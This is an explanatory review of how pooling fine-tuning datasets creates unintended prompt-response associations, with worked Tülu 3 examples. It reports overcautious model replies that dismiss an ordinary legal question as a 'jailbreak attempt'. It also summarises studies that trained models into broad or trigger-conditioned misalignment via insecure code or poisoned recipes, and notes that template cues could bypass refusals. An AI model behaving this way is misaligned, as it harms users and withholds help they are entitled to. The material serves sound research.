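# Confounding in pooled fine-tuning datasets: how unintended associations arise and how to test for them before training

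## How fine-tuning mixtures are built, and why they resemble observational data

Developers finish training a language model on a mixture, a pool of examples from many datasets, each built to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems or refusing dangerous requests. The datasets also differ in formatting, phrasing and typical answer length. In the pooled data, these incidental properties are correlated with the behaviours, and a model can learn those correlations along with the behaviours themselves. Statisticians call this confounding and studied it long before language models existed.

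Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2025, shows what such a link may look like in a model's behavior. When a user asks "Is 5+8=13?", it replies that the sum is incorrect and then gives the correct answer as 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports this exchange and a test of about sixty rewordings of a similar question, each tried 20 times. The model denied the sum every time when asked "Is 2+5=7?" or "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Can 2+5=7?" It evidently has the arithmetic right, and something in the wording triggers the denial, though the researchers saw no clear pattern of syntax or formatting in the wordings that do so. Anthropic does not publish its training data, so the explanation from training data remains a conjecture for Haiku. Testing such explanations requires a model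 whose training data are open.

### The stages of post-training

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, commonly in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the model until it gives those responses a high probability. For $N$ pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and a response $y_i$, training minimises

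$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Preference training comes next. Here each prompt has a better and a worse response, and training shifts probability towards the better one; a common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and a score decides which of them become more likely. For a mathematics problem the score can come from a program that checks the final answer.

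SFT is the natural place to look for unintended lessons because the model imitates whole responses, including their incidental style. Later training stages do not reliably remove these lessons. Murray and colleagues saw some weaken and others strengthen after DPO and reinforcement learning.

Developers combine many sources because no single dataset covers everything an assistant should do, and they have evidence that variety helps. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes experiments that added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time to a base of 100,000 reasoning examples. Each dataset generally helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mixture included a portion of each. Adding examples of precise instruction following raised the score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4, but the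 score on one coding test fell from 35.4 to 25.0. These trials measured changes in skill and were not designed to detect a new link between the wording of a prompt and the kind of answer it gets.

Recent mixtures are larger still. The SFT mixture in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) has about 3.16 million examples, for a model small enough to run on a phone-class device. Its developers sort their data into 1,511 fine-grained categories to set quotas, which balance topics and skills but don't by themselves control which phrasing accompanies which kind of answer. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes about 5.27 million SFT examples, followed by separate pools of reinforcement-learning prompts for code, instruction following, mathematics and agents. The eight-stage recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) relies on public SFT datasets, many of them used as released. Datasets used this way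 keep their quirks, and the same public datasets appear in many mixtures.

### What the Tülu 3 mixture contains

The best-studied case is Tülu 3, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released in late 2024 with its full training data. Ai2 used the same SFT mixture of about 940,000 examples to train models of three sizes.

| Behaviour | Main sources, with approximate numbers of examples |
|---|---|
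| Mathematics | Persona MATH 150,000; NuminaMath 64,000; OpenMathInstruct 2 50,000; Persona GSM 50,000; Persona Algebra 20,000 |
| Coding | Evol CodeAlpaca 107,000; Persona Python 35,000 |
| General conversation | WildChat 100,000; No Robots 9,500; OpenAssistant 7,000 |
| Many languages | Aya 100,000 |
| Refusing and pushing back | WildJailbreak 50,000; WildGuardMix 50,000; CoCoNot 11,000 |
| Language tasks, science and tables | FLAN v2 90,000; SciRIFF 10,000; TableGPT 5,000 |
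| Explicit constraints | Persona IF 30,000 |

A further couple of hundred prompts teach the model its own name and maker.

Each dataset in the table is a *source*. WildChat holds conversations that real users had with a chatbot, while a language model wrote each prompt in the synthetic "Persona" sets from the point of view of an invented person. The two therefore probably read differently. A *surface feature* is a property of a prompt's form that should not by itself decide what kind of answer follows, such as formal vocabulary, a fixed question template, or LaTeX (markup for typesetting formulas). A *response type* is the kind of answer, such as code, a refusal, a rebuttal, or a one-word reply.

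Responses also differ by source. Olmo 3 reuses several of Tülu 3's prompt sets, including those for safety, but its developers generated new responses. They used QwQ-32B for code and precise instruction following, and DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety. Any mannerism of DeepSeek R1 therefore enters Olmo 3's training data mainly with conversational and safety prompts. *idSCD* (2026) uses such regularities to infer whether a dataset was in the training mixture, by looking in a trained classifier for the links between keywords and labels that the dataset leaves there.

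### Why nobody can read a mixture as an experiment

Suppose a team wants a model whose use of code does not depend on how formally a user writes. It could design the data for that purpose. It would gather requests, some that call for code and some that call for prose, and toss a coin for each to decide whether the wording is formal or plain. Wording and response type would then vary independently. If $F$ is the surface feature and $R$ the response type, the data would satisfy

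$$P(F, R) = P(F)\,P(R)$$

up to chance, and attention to the wording would not help the model to predict whether code comes next.

The builders of a real coding dataset choose a style, or inherit one from the model that generated the prompts, and everyone who later adds the dataset to a mixture takes the style and the code together. Because style isn't assigned at random, the mixture resembles observational data, such as the hospital records that epidemiologists use. Doctors decide who gets a drug, so patients on it differ from other patients in age and in how ill they are. A simple comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the drug with the reasons for prescribing it.

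A causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, makes the structure plain. One arrow goes from the source to the surface feature and another from the source to the response type:

$$F \leftarrow S \rightarrow R$$

No arrow joins $F$ and $R$, but they can still be associated in the pool because $S$ influences both. This is *confounding*. The arrow from source to response type represents two influences. The builders of a source choose its tasks, and coding tasks call for code. They also choose how the responses read, down to the closing phrase. The graph is an idealisation, since a source can also contain a direct link between $F$ and $R$, for instance if its builders use one question template only for claims they want the model to reject.

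The source label $S$ never appears in the SFT objective, which contains only prompts and responses. It matters nonetheless. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the distribution of responses in the pool is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, s).$$

A model can predict well by inferring which source a prompt probably came from and answering as that source's examples do. Any surface feature that indicates the source makes this inference more accurate. This works on the training data and lowers the loss, but it can fail on a user's prompt. For example, if elaborate, formal prompts came mostly from a coding source, a user who asks about a rental contract in that style might get a Python function.

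Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, draw a similar graph for a single curated dataset. In their graph, the curator's intent determines both the task and an incidental trait, such as a persona or a political slant. They support it with an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws and found that it gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. The effect did not appear when the same code had an educational framing. Every example in the first dataset carried the trait, so the data alone could not separate the trait from the task. A mixture offers a better chance of separating them because its sources have different curators, and a trait and task that always occur together in one source may not in another.

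Developers also have advantages that epidemiologists usually lack. The confounder is on record if someone noted where each example came from, and developers can still change the data before training. The main obstacle is a lack of *overlap*. Overlap, also called positivity in causal inference, means that each relevant combination of feature and response type occurs often enough to compare. For example, formal and plain prompts should each appear often enough with both code and prose answers. If the mixture has hardly any formal prompts with prose answers, no adjustment can recover how the model should treat them. A larger dataset does not guarantee overlap, because another hundred thousand examples from the same coding dataset would mostly fall into combinations that were already common.

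### Which associations are unintended

Most associations in a mixture are intentional. Developers want programming terms in a prompt to make code more likely, but they don't want formal vocabulary to have that effect. The two can look identical in a table of counts because both are common in coding sources and rarer elsewhere, so correlations alone can't show which association the developers intended.

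Several different rules can fit the same training data perfectly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions. At least three rules fit those pictures perfectly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training set favours it, and the paper describes the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder".

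Gilligan-Lee and colleagues come closest to a statistical criterion. They call a correlation spurious if it holds only because of how the dataset was produced. Their method assumes that such a correlation will be surprising under the pretrained model and so produce an unusually large and consistent change in its weights. Surprise is useful for finding correlations to review, but it can't establish that they are spurious, because developers often want post-training to teach something the base model would not predict, such as the name of the company that made it. The paper advises practitioners to inspect what the method finds and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it.

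For each behaviour, Murray and colleagues write a plain-language rubric for when it is appropriate and when it is not, and a second language model scores responses against it. Some cases are still arguable. Several commercial models answered simple everyday requests with code, which the researchers concede was not necessarily a bad solution, only more than the user had asked for. Two developers could reasonably write different rubrics and so find different numbers of unintended associations in the same mixture.

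### Shortcuts and artefacts before 2025

Researchers first met the problem at scale in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the standard datasets, crowd workers read a first sentence and wrote three new ones, one for each label. A program that sees only the new sentence should do little better than guess, which gives about 34 per cent on SNLI, the best-known of these datasets. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone, and it got 67 per cent right on SNLI and about 53 per cent on MultiNLI, a more varied successor. The workers had often written "not" or "nobody" to make a contradiction, and added a purpose to make a sentence that was merely possible. The paper stresses that no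 single example is wrong and that the skew lies in the distribution. A reviewer who checks a fine-tuning dataset one example at a time can miss the problem for the same reason.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied such a test to ten datasets and urged dataset builders to report it routinely. Replacing crowd workers with language models does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues to the label in model-written sentences, and classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. Synthetic sources may therefore share quirks even when different models generated them.

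Geirhos and colleagues use the term shortcut learning for cases like these, in which a model follows a rule that works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails elsewhere. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays pooled from several hospitals but poorly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the picture, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The hospital corresponds to the source in a fine-tuning mixture, and the token to a surface feature.

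Work on post-training data is recent. In December 2025, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* searched 10,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples for prompt features that co-occur with response features, and found mathematics prompts whose answers contain the phrase "I hope it is correct". Two months later, Murray and colleagues named the general pattern *chunky post-training*, after the separate chunks of data that developers assemble. They distinguish it from classical shortcut learning, where the right feature is usually well defined. A post-training data source shows that a behaviour should occur, but rarely specifies the full range of prompts where it should.

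## How pooling sources creates an association that no source contains

A developer can check every dataset in a mixture separately and find no link between the form of a prompt and the kind of answer it gets, yet the pooled data can still contain a strong one. A short arithmetic derivation shows where the link comes from and how strong it will be.

### The pooling formula

Take all the prompts in a mixture that have some surface feature $F$, such as LaTeX. Each came from exactly one source $s$, so the share of them that received response type $R$ is a sum over sources:

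$$P(R \mid F) = \sum_s P(R, s \mid F) = \sum_s P(R \mid F, s)\,P(s \mid F).$$

$P(R \mid F, s)$ is the rate of the response among prompts with the feature in source $s$. The weight $P(s \mid F)$ is the share of all prompts with the feature that come from that source. The same identity holds for prompts without the feature ($\neg F$), but with the weights $P(s \mid \neg F)$. The two sets of weights differ whenever the feature is more common in some sources than in others.

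Now suppose that feature and response are independent in every source, so that $P(R \mid F, s) = P(R \mid \neg F, s) = P(R \mid s)$. Subtracting one identity from the other gives

$$P(R \mid F) - P(R \mid \neg F) = \sum_s P(R \mid s)\,\big[P(s \mid F) - P(s \mid \neg F)\big].$$

For a pool of just two sources, $A$ and $B$, this simplifies to a product:

$$\big[P(R \mid A) - P(R \mid B)\big] \times \big[P(A \mid F) - P(A \mid \neg F)\big].$$

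The first bracket measures how much the sources differ in their responses, and the second measures how well the feature predicts the source. The pooled association is zero if either bracket is zero and large if both are large, even if the builders of each source carefully kept feature and response apart. The formula doesn't include the number of examples, so doubling every source leaves the association unchanged. With more than two sources, the terms can partly cancel, for instance if formal prompts are common in both a coding source and a source of legal prose.

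### LaTeX and sympy in Tülu 3's mathematics data

NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's mathematics sources, makes up 6.8 per cent of the mixture. Murray and colleagues report that 23 per cent of its prompts contain LaTeX, against 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sources, and that 65 per cent of its responses use sympy, a Python package for symbolic algebra. The data's origin explains both patterns. Numina, the project that built the dataset, describes it as more than 70,000 competition problems with solutions that GPT-4 generated by "tool-integrated reasoning", meaning that the solutions include program code. Competition problems often contain typeset formulas, and a model that solves them with code will often use an algebra package.

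These proportions do not measure how often LaTeX and sympy occur together, so a full table needs assumptions. Suppose NuminaMath has 64,000 examples and the other mathematics sources have 270,000, the sum of the four sizes Ai2 lists. Suppose also that no response outside NuminaMath uses sympy, and that inside NuminaMath a prompt is equally likely to get a sympy response whether or not it contains LaTeX.

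| | Prompts with LaTeX | of which sympy | Prompts without LaTeX | of which sympy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 14,720 | 9,568 (65%) | 49,280 | 32,032 (65%) | 0 |
| Other mathematics sources | 189 | 0 (0%) | 269,811 | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Pool | 14,909 | 9,568 (64%) | 319,091 | 32,032 (10%) | 54 points |

In the pool, a prompt with LaTeX is more than six times as likely to get a sympy response as one without, although LaTeX makes no difference within either source. This happens because NuminaMath supplies 98.7 per cent of the prompts with LaTeX but only 15.4 per cent of those without, a gap of 83 points. Multiplying that by the 65-point gap in sympy use between the two sources gives the 54 points in the last row. Tülu 3 seems to have learned the association, since it used sympy more often when Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics problems.

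Some assumptions matter much more than others, but neither of the following changes would alter the conclusion. If the other sources had 220,000 examples instead of 270,000, the rate without LaTeX would be 12 per cent instead of 10. If instead 5 per cent of the responses in those sources used sympy, the rate would be 14 per cent.

It is a bigger assumption that LaTeX in the prompt and sympy in the response are independent within NuminaMath. The two reported proportions are compatible with any rate of sympy among its LaTeX prompts, from 0 to 100 per cent, because the 22,400 responses without sympy outnumber the 14,720 prompts with LaTeX. A real link within the source would not be surprising, since NuminaMath contains problems about both quadratic functions and slices of pizza, and an algebra package is more useful for the former.

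The count of LaTeX prompts is the weakest part of this calculation. NuminaMath puts its formulas between dollar signs. Of ten Persona MATH prompts in a preview of Ai2's data, at least two also contain LaTeX, but they mark it with backslashes and parentheses. A search for dollar signs would miss them, which may be why the figure for the other sources is as low as 0.07 per cent. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also suggests that the other sources contain more LaTeX. In its sample, LaTeX is among the prompt features associated with the closing phrase "I hope it is correct", and Murray and colleagues found that phrase in over 100,000 examples, more than NuminaMath contains. If one in five Persona MATH prompts had LaTeX and none of them got a sympy response, the pooled rates would be 21 per cent with LaTeX and 11 per cent without. Most of the association would then be with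 dollar-sign notation rather than with LaTeX in general. A team that runs this calculation on its own mixture should therefore first decide what counts as the feature.

### Simpson's paradox

In 1903 George Udny Yule warned that pooling records of different kinds can lead to false conclusions, as *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts. Yule called the resulting associations "illusory" and proposed measuring association while holding other variables constant.

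The effect is a special case of Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups makes an association appear, disappear or reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates the paradox with numbers that Edward Simpson published in 1951. A treatment has a higher success rate than no treatment among men (61 against 57 per cent) and among women (44 against 40 per cent), yet in the whole population both rates are 50 per cent. This happens because men recover more often with or without treatment, and they make up a smaller share of the treated group than of the untreated group. Yule's version, in which the association appears only in the pooled data, is typical of variables that share a common cause. For example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache, but the association disappears among people who drank the same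 amount the night before. In the table above, the source is the common cause, as alcohol is in this example.

Pooling can also reverse an association. Suppose all the totals for NuminaMath stayed the same, but its LaTeX prompts got a sympy response 50 per cent of the time and its other prompts 69 per cent. Within that source, sympy would be less likely with LaTeX than without it. In the pool, the rates would be 49 per cent with LaTeX and 11 per cent without, so a developer who looked only at the pool would still wrongly conclude that LaTeX makes sympy much more likely.

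For an association to appear or reverse in this way, the grouping variable must be related to both other variables. The encyclopedia presents this as a theorem, and the product of two brackets derived earlier is a simple case. If every source used LaTeX in the same share of its prompts, the weights would be equal and pooling could not create a link. Pooling also could not create one if every source used sympy at the same rate.

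The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which the paradox's reversals occur in at most about 3 per cent of cases. Those simulations draw the tables at random, whereas developers choose the sources in a fine-tuning mixture. They add a source because its responses differ from those they already have, and its prompts usually differ too because someone else wrote them, so both brackets tend to be large.

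### Four routes to an unintended association

Confounding between sources is only one way a model can learn an unintended association. Three others need separate names because a comparison within each source, which exposes confounding, can fail to detect them or give misleading results.

A source can contain an artefact of its own. Tülu 3 often ends its answer to a two-part mathematics problem with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues traced the habit to one subset of the mathematics data and found that 93 per cent of examples with parts numbered "1." and "2." have the phrase. This looks like such an artefact, in which case the fault lies in the factor $P(R \mid F, s)$ for that subset in the pooling formula, and changing the weights can't repair it. But if problems in the same subset without numbered parts get the phrase just as often, the numbering only marks the source, and the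 case is one of confounding. The words "not" and "nobody" in SNLI's contradictions are a clearer example of an artefact, since they distinguish examples within a single dataset.

In other mixtures, some combinations of feature and response are empty. If a source has no prompts with the feature, $P(R \mid F, s)$ is undefined for that source and cannot be compared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a recipe dataset with two empty combinations, since every fish dish contains a poisonous ingredient and every other dish is safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a version with 20 per cent poisonous recipes and then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The data did not determine whether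 the harm was tied to these particular recipes, to fish, or to anything to do with the sea, so what the model learned depended on its own tendencies.

The last route is a behaviour that the data demonstrate without showing where it should stop. In CoCoNot, the Tülu 3 source that teaches the model to push back, about 250 examples correctly deny the premise of questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The data lack similar questions about something the person did invent. Likewise, about 220 prompts teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, but none shows what to say when a user asks who made another model. These gaps may exist because no one thought of the missing examples. A developer could also search each source for a stray correlation and find none, because the behaviour never varies there.

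The routes can overlap. The invention questions also include no examples that pair the question template with a plain answer, and NuminaMath may contain a real link besides the one that pooling creates. Identifying the dominant route is still useful because the remedies differ. Reweighting the sources can weaken confounding, but fixing an artefact requires editing the examples, and the other two routes require creating new ones.

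### The curator's intent as a common cause

So far the source has stood at the top of the causal graph, but people build sources, and their decisions come first. The graph by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore starts from the curator's intent $C$, which shapes both the task $T$ and a persona $S$ that all the examples share:

$$T \leftarrow C \rightarrow S.$$

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use $S$ here for the persona, not for a source. Their main example is Betley and colleagues' insecure code, which had flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. After training on it, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, a broad effect that Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*. By Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' account, GPT-4o wrote the code after being told to hide subtle vulnerabilities in it, as a malicious actor would.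 Every example therefore trained the model to write flawed code and also carried a trace of malice.

To explain why the effect spreads, they write the model's response as a weighted average over the personas it might adopt:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x).$$

This has the same form as the pooling formula, with personas in place of sources. Before fine-tuning, the weights $P(p \mid x)$ favor personas that suit the prompt, such as a teacher for a child's question or an engineer for a question about software security. Training on examples that all share one persona raises that persona's weight. The paper's central claim is that the weight rises for every prompt, even on subjects that aren't in the dataset.

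The persona never varies within the dataset, so its association with the task can be seen only by comparison with the model's earlier training data, where most code does not come from someone with flaws to hide. The same is true when only one source in a mixture teaches a given task.

Betley and colleagues built two control datasets that can be used to test this account, and Dubiński and colleagues describe and reuse them. The first pairs the original user requests with secure code. The second keeps the insecure code word for word but changes the requests, so that the user asks for vulnerable code and gives a legitimate reason, such as a class on secure programming. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause the effect.

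Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take the educational control as evidence for their graph, but their reading needs one adjustment because the original and educational datasets differ only in the user's side of the conversation. The assistant's replies are identical, so any trace of malice that the original instruction left in the code remains in the educational version. The curator's intent can therefore matter only through what the request and reply together imply about the assistant. Betley and colleagues similarly suggested that a stated purpose gives the model an explanation for the insecure code that doesn't involve bad intentions.

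Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a second complication when they trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and varied the test. On the usual questions, the model gave almost no misaligned answers, as before. They then put the same questions in a wrapper that resembled the training prompts, with a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate. With the wrapper, 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned on average, compared with 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the wrapper, so the wrapper alone did not cause the misalignment. For GPT-4.1, at least, the educational framing had tied the misaligned persona to prompts that resembled the educational ones rather than removing it. This contradicts the idea that the model learns a harmless "educator" persona that spreads evenly to all prompts.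 It fits better with a model that infers which dataset a prompt resembles and answers accordingly, as in the pooling formula.

The size of emergent misalignment also depends heavily on how one counts it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on the insecure code and scored 59.1 per cent of its answers as misaligned. After they discarded incoherent answers, the figure was 4.0 per cent. (Their training method, GRASP, brought both figures to zero.)

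They also tested the explanation on real Reddit posts about personal finance. They selected 3,407 posts, of which 70 per cent leaned right politically and 30 per cent were neutral, and fine-tuned a small model on them. On topics such as healthcare, immigration and gun control, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Since 30 per cent of the posts were neutral, the slant did not have to be in every example to spread. However, this compares the fine-tuned model with the model before any fine-tuning, so some of the shift may come from Reddit's general tone rather than the selection of right-leaning posts.

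### Whether reading the whole prompt protects a model

The pooling formula conditions on a single feature, but a language model reads the entire prompt, so it could choose its method based on the problem alone and ignore the LaTeX. If the task $T$ fully determined the response type, then $P(R \mid T, F) = P(R \mid T)$, and the formatting would not help a model that recognised the task. The 54-point difference in the LaTeX example would then be real but harmless.

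A definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on predicting which algorithm will do well on a problem, helps to locate the disagreement. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and during deployment it does not. With the task as the core and the surface feature as the candidate for a spurious part, this becomes

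$$R \not\perp F \mid T \ \text{ in training}, \qquad R \perp F \mid T \ \text{ in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ stands for independence. The objection amounts to a denial of the first condition: once the model knows the task, the surface feature has nothing to add. Whether that is true depends on the mixture.

In Tülu 3's mathematics data, the type of problem probably does not determine the style of answer. NuminaMath includes a word problem about how many slices of pizza a customer gets from 15 pizzas of three sizes. OpenMathInstruct 2, another of the sources, has one about a farmer who divides 360 apples over four months. These are the same kind of task at about the same level, but NuminaMath uses sympy in 65 per cent of its responses and OpenMathInstruct 2 is assumed here never to use it. A model that recognises a school word problem still can't tell which style of answer to expect unless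 it knows something about the source. Any clue to the source, such as LaTeX or a turn of phrase, therefore lowers the training loss, even for a model that understands the problem perfectly. Seeing the whole prompt makes this worse in one respect, because a longer text contains more clues to its source.

The objection also fails if task and feature always occur together, as shape and position did in the pictures of stars and moons, because the loss is then the same whichever one the model learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites cases in which networks relied on one of two equally predictive features, and even cases in which they relied more on the less predictive one. So it isn't safe to assume that the model will learn the task rather than the feature.

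The objection does hold when the data separate formality from the type of request, so that requests for code are answered with code and requests for prose with prose, whether the wording is formal or plain. A model that relied on formality would then predict less accurately than one that relied on the request, and training would push it towards the request. But a few counterexamples may not be enough if formality is much easier to learn than the task.

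Experiments suggest that this problem occurs in language models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech such as determiner, noun, verb. Models can learn to associate a template with a subject area, and the association sometimes overrides the meaning of the prompt. In OLMo 2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, training on a synthetic dataset with such associations lowered performance on questions about named entities. The same weakness could be used to bypass refusals in OLMo 2 and GPT-4o. Shaib recommends more varied syntax within each subject area, which would supply the combinations of syntax and subject that the training data lacked.

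## Unintended associations traced to the training data of Tülu 3

Ai2 published all of the about 940,000 examples it used for Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, so anyone who sees the model do something odd can look for the data that caused it. With so many examples, though, it is hard to know what to search for. Murray and colleagues built two tools to help. SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) finds prompts on which a model misbehaves, and TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) looks for the training examples responsible. For two of the behaviours they found, they also retrained models on altered data, which is the most direct way to establish a cause.

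### How SURF searches for failures

SURF needs a rubric that says when a behaviour is appropriate, and a large stock of prompt attributes. An attribute is a short description such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". A language model wrote the stock by describing the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
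2. Send each prompt to the model under test.
3. Have a judge, Claude Opus 4.5, score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure that a user would find unwarranted.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far, and make the attributes behind them more likely in the next round.

In the first round every attribute is equally likely. After that, the weight of an attribute $a$ is

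$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a \in A_j} s_j,$$

where $j$ runs over the prompts kept so far, $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of attributes that went into it. Suppose an attribute helped to produce three of the kept prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 75. Its weight is 245, so the next round draws it more than three times as often as an attribute behind a single prompt that scored 75. Each search tends to settle on its own kind of prompt, so the researchers typically run 15 side by side, for up to 20 rounds each.

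In the search for unwarranted rebuttals, for example, the judge gave a score of 91 to a response in which a model, asked whether it remembered Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law, dismissed the question as a "fabricated jailbreak attempt". Another response scored 73 for doubting a user's account of their own doctorate because the names in it sounded too generic.

SURF requires only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models whose weights and data are secret. Because such a persistent search could turn up flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 responses to every version. Most of the average failure rates were in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. The failures are therefore repeatable, but the test didn't measure how often ordinary users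 write such prompts.

### How TURF traces a failure to the training data

TURF first uses a language model to write ten attributes for every prompt and ten for every response in the training data, or about 9.4 million of each for Tülu 3. An embedding model then turns each attribute into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups, placing "informal tone" and "casual register" together, for example. Embedding whole prompts worked much worse because subject and style were hard to separate.

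Tracing starts from one failing prompt and its response. A first judge describes the response in ten attributes without seeing the rubric, and a second judge, who does see it, picks the three most responsible for the failure. TURF uses two judges because a single judge who knew the rubric tended to write descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which don't help find similar training data. For each of the three attributes, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data, looks up their prompts, and counts how often each of the 25,000 attribute groups occurs among those prompts. The proposed trigger is whichever attribute of the failing prompt belongs to the group with the highest count.

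In the paper's worked example, a user asks for an explanation of mergesort in ten words or fewer, without code, and the model replies at length with code. The group for prompts that mention a programming concept gets 847 hits out of 1,000, compared with 312 for the Python group and 3 for the Korean group. TURF therefore attributes this behavior to the mention of a programming concept.

These counts need careful reading. They estimate how common a cue is among training examples that show the behaviour, $P(F \mid R)$, while what the model does depends on how common the behaviour is among prompts with the cue, $P(R \mid F)$. A cue that occurs in most prompts, such as being in English, would get a high count for almost any failure. Dividing by the cue's overall frequency removes this problem, and the resulting ratio is the same in both directions:

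$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(F)} = \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R)}.$$

TURF does not make this correction. It also does not use each example's source, so it can't distinguish an association within one source from one that appears only when the sources are pooled. Its output is best treated as hypotheses to test with counts by source and experiments on the model.

### Wording and formatting that change the answer

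SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. TURF traced this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits out of 1,000. Murray and colleagues give the example of "elucidate", which occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 per cent of them in a single coding source, CodeAlpaca. This works out at about 16 uses per 1,000 examples in CodeAlpaca and fewer than 0.4 per 1,000 in the rest of the mixture. The word is rare even in CodeAlpaca, but a training prompt that contains it very probably came from there. The evidence consists of a correlation in the data and examples of the failure. The paper reports no experiment that adds formal words to plain requests and measures how much more code the model returns, so the size of the effect is unknown.

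To test the effect of LaTeX, the researchers added LaTeX markup to questions from MetaMathQA, a public set of mathematics problems, without changing their meaning. For example, they put dollar signs around numbers such as 250,000. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50 per cent and its accuracy fell. Tülu 3 cannot run the code it writes, so after a call to sympy it makes up the output, which is often wrong.

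If the 50 per cent is a relative increase, LaTeX made sympy 1.5 times as likely, whereas the rough calculation for the pooled data gave a ratio of more than six. The model's output evidently depends on the content of the problem as well as its formatting, and MetaMathQA's problems may resemble sources that never use sympy. The added markup is also clumsy, which could confuse any model. That might explain part of the loss of accuracy, but it would not explain why Tülu 3 used sympy in particular more often.

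Tülu 3's training data contain exercises in extracting information from a text, with section labels such as "Context:" and instructions to answer only yes or no. In another experiment, Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, in the style of these exercises but without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70 per cent shorter on average, often shrinking to a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent. Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model with different training data, changed little in length or accuracy, so the rewriting hadn't made the questions harder in general. Qwen2 also has a different base model, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that Tülu 3's post-training data caused the change. Retraining Tülu 3 without the extraction exercises would show whether they were responsible.

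Tülu 3 does worse on logic problems with this formatting because it gives a short answer at once instead of first working through the problem in writing. Anyone comparing models on a benchmark that happens to use this layout would underestimate how well Tülu 3 reasons.

The same method, adding a cue to existing prompts and comparing how often the behaviour occurred, was used to measure several other links. Tülu 3 gave much shorter answers to simple English questions when they were translated into Malay. Asked in English how many planets there are, it lists all eight and explains what happened to Pluto, but in Malay it gives only the number. The words "Write a Python function" made it skip its usual introductory line before the code. A backstory about a character in a mathematics problem changed the format of the solution. None of these effects is serious, and a developer might even prefer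 code without an introduction. But a Malay speaker gets less help than an English speaker, probably because of how the answers in a multilingual dataset were written.

### Where "I hope it is correct" came from

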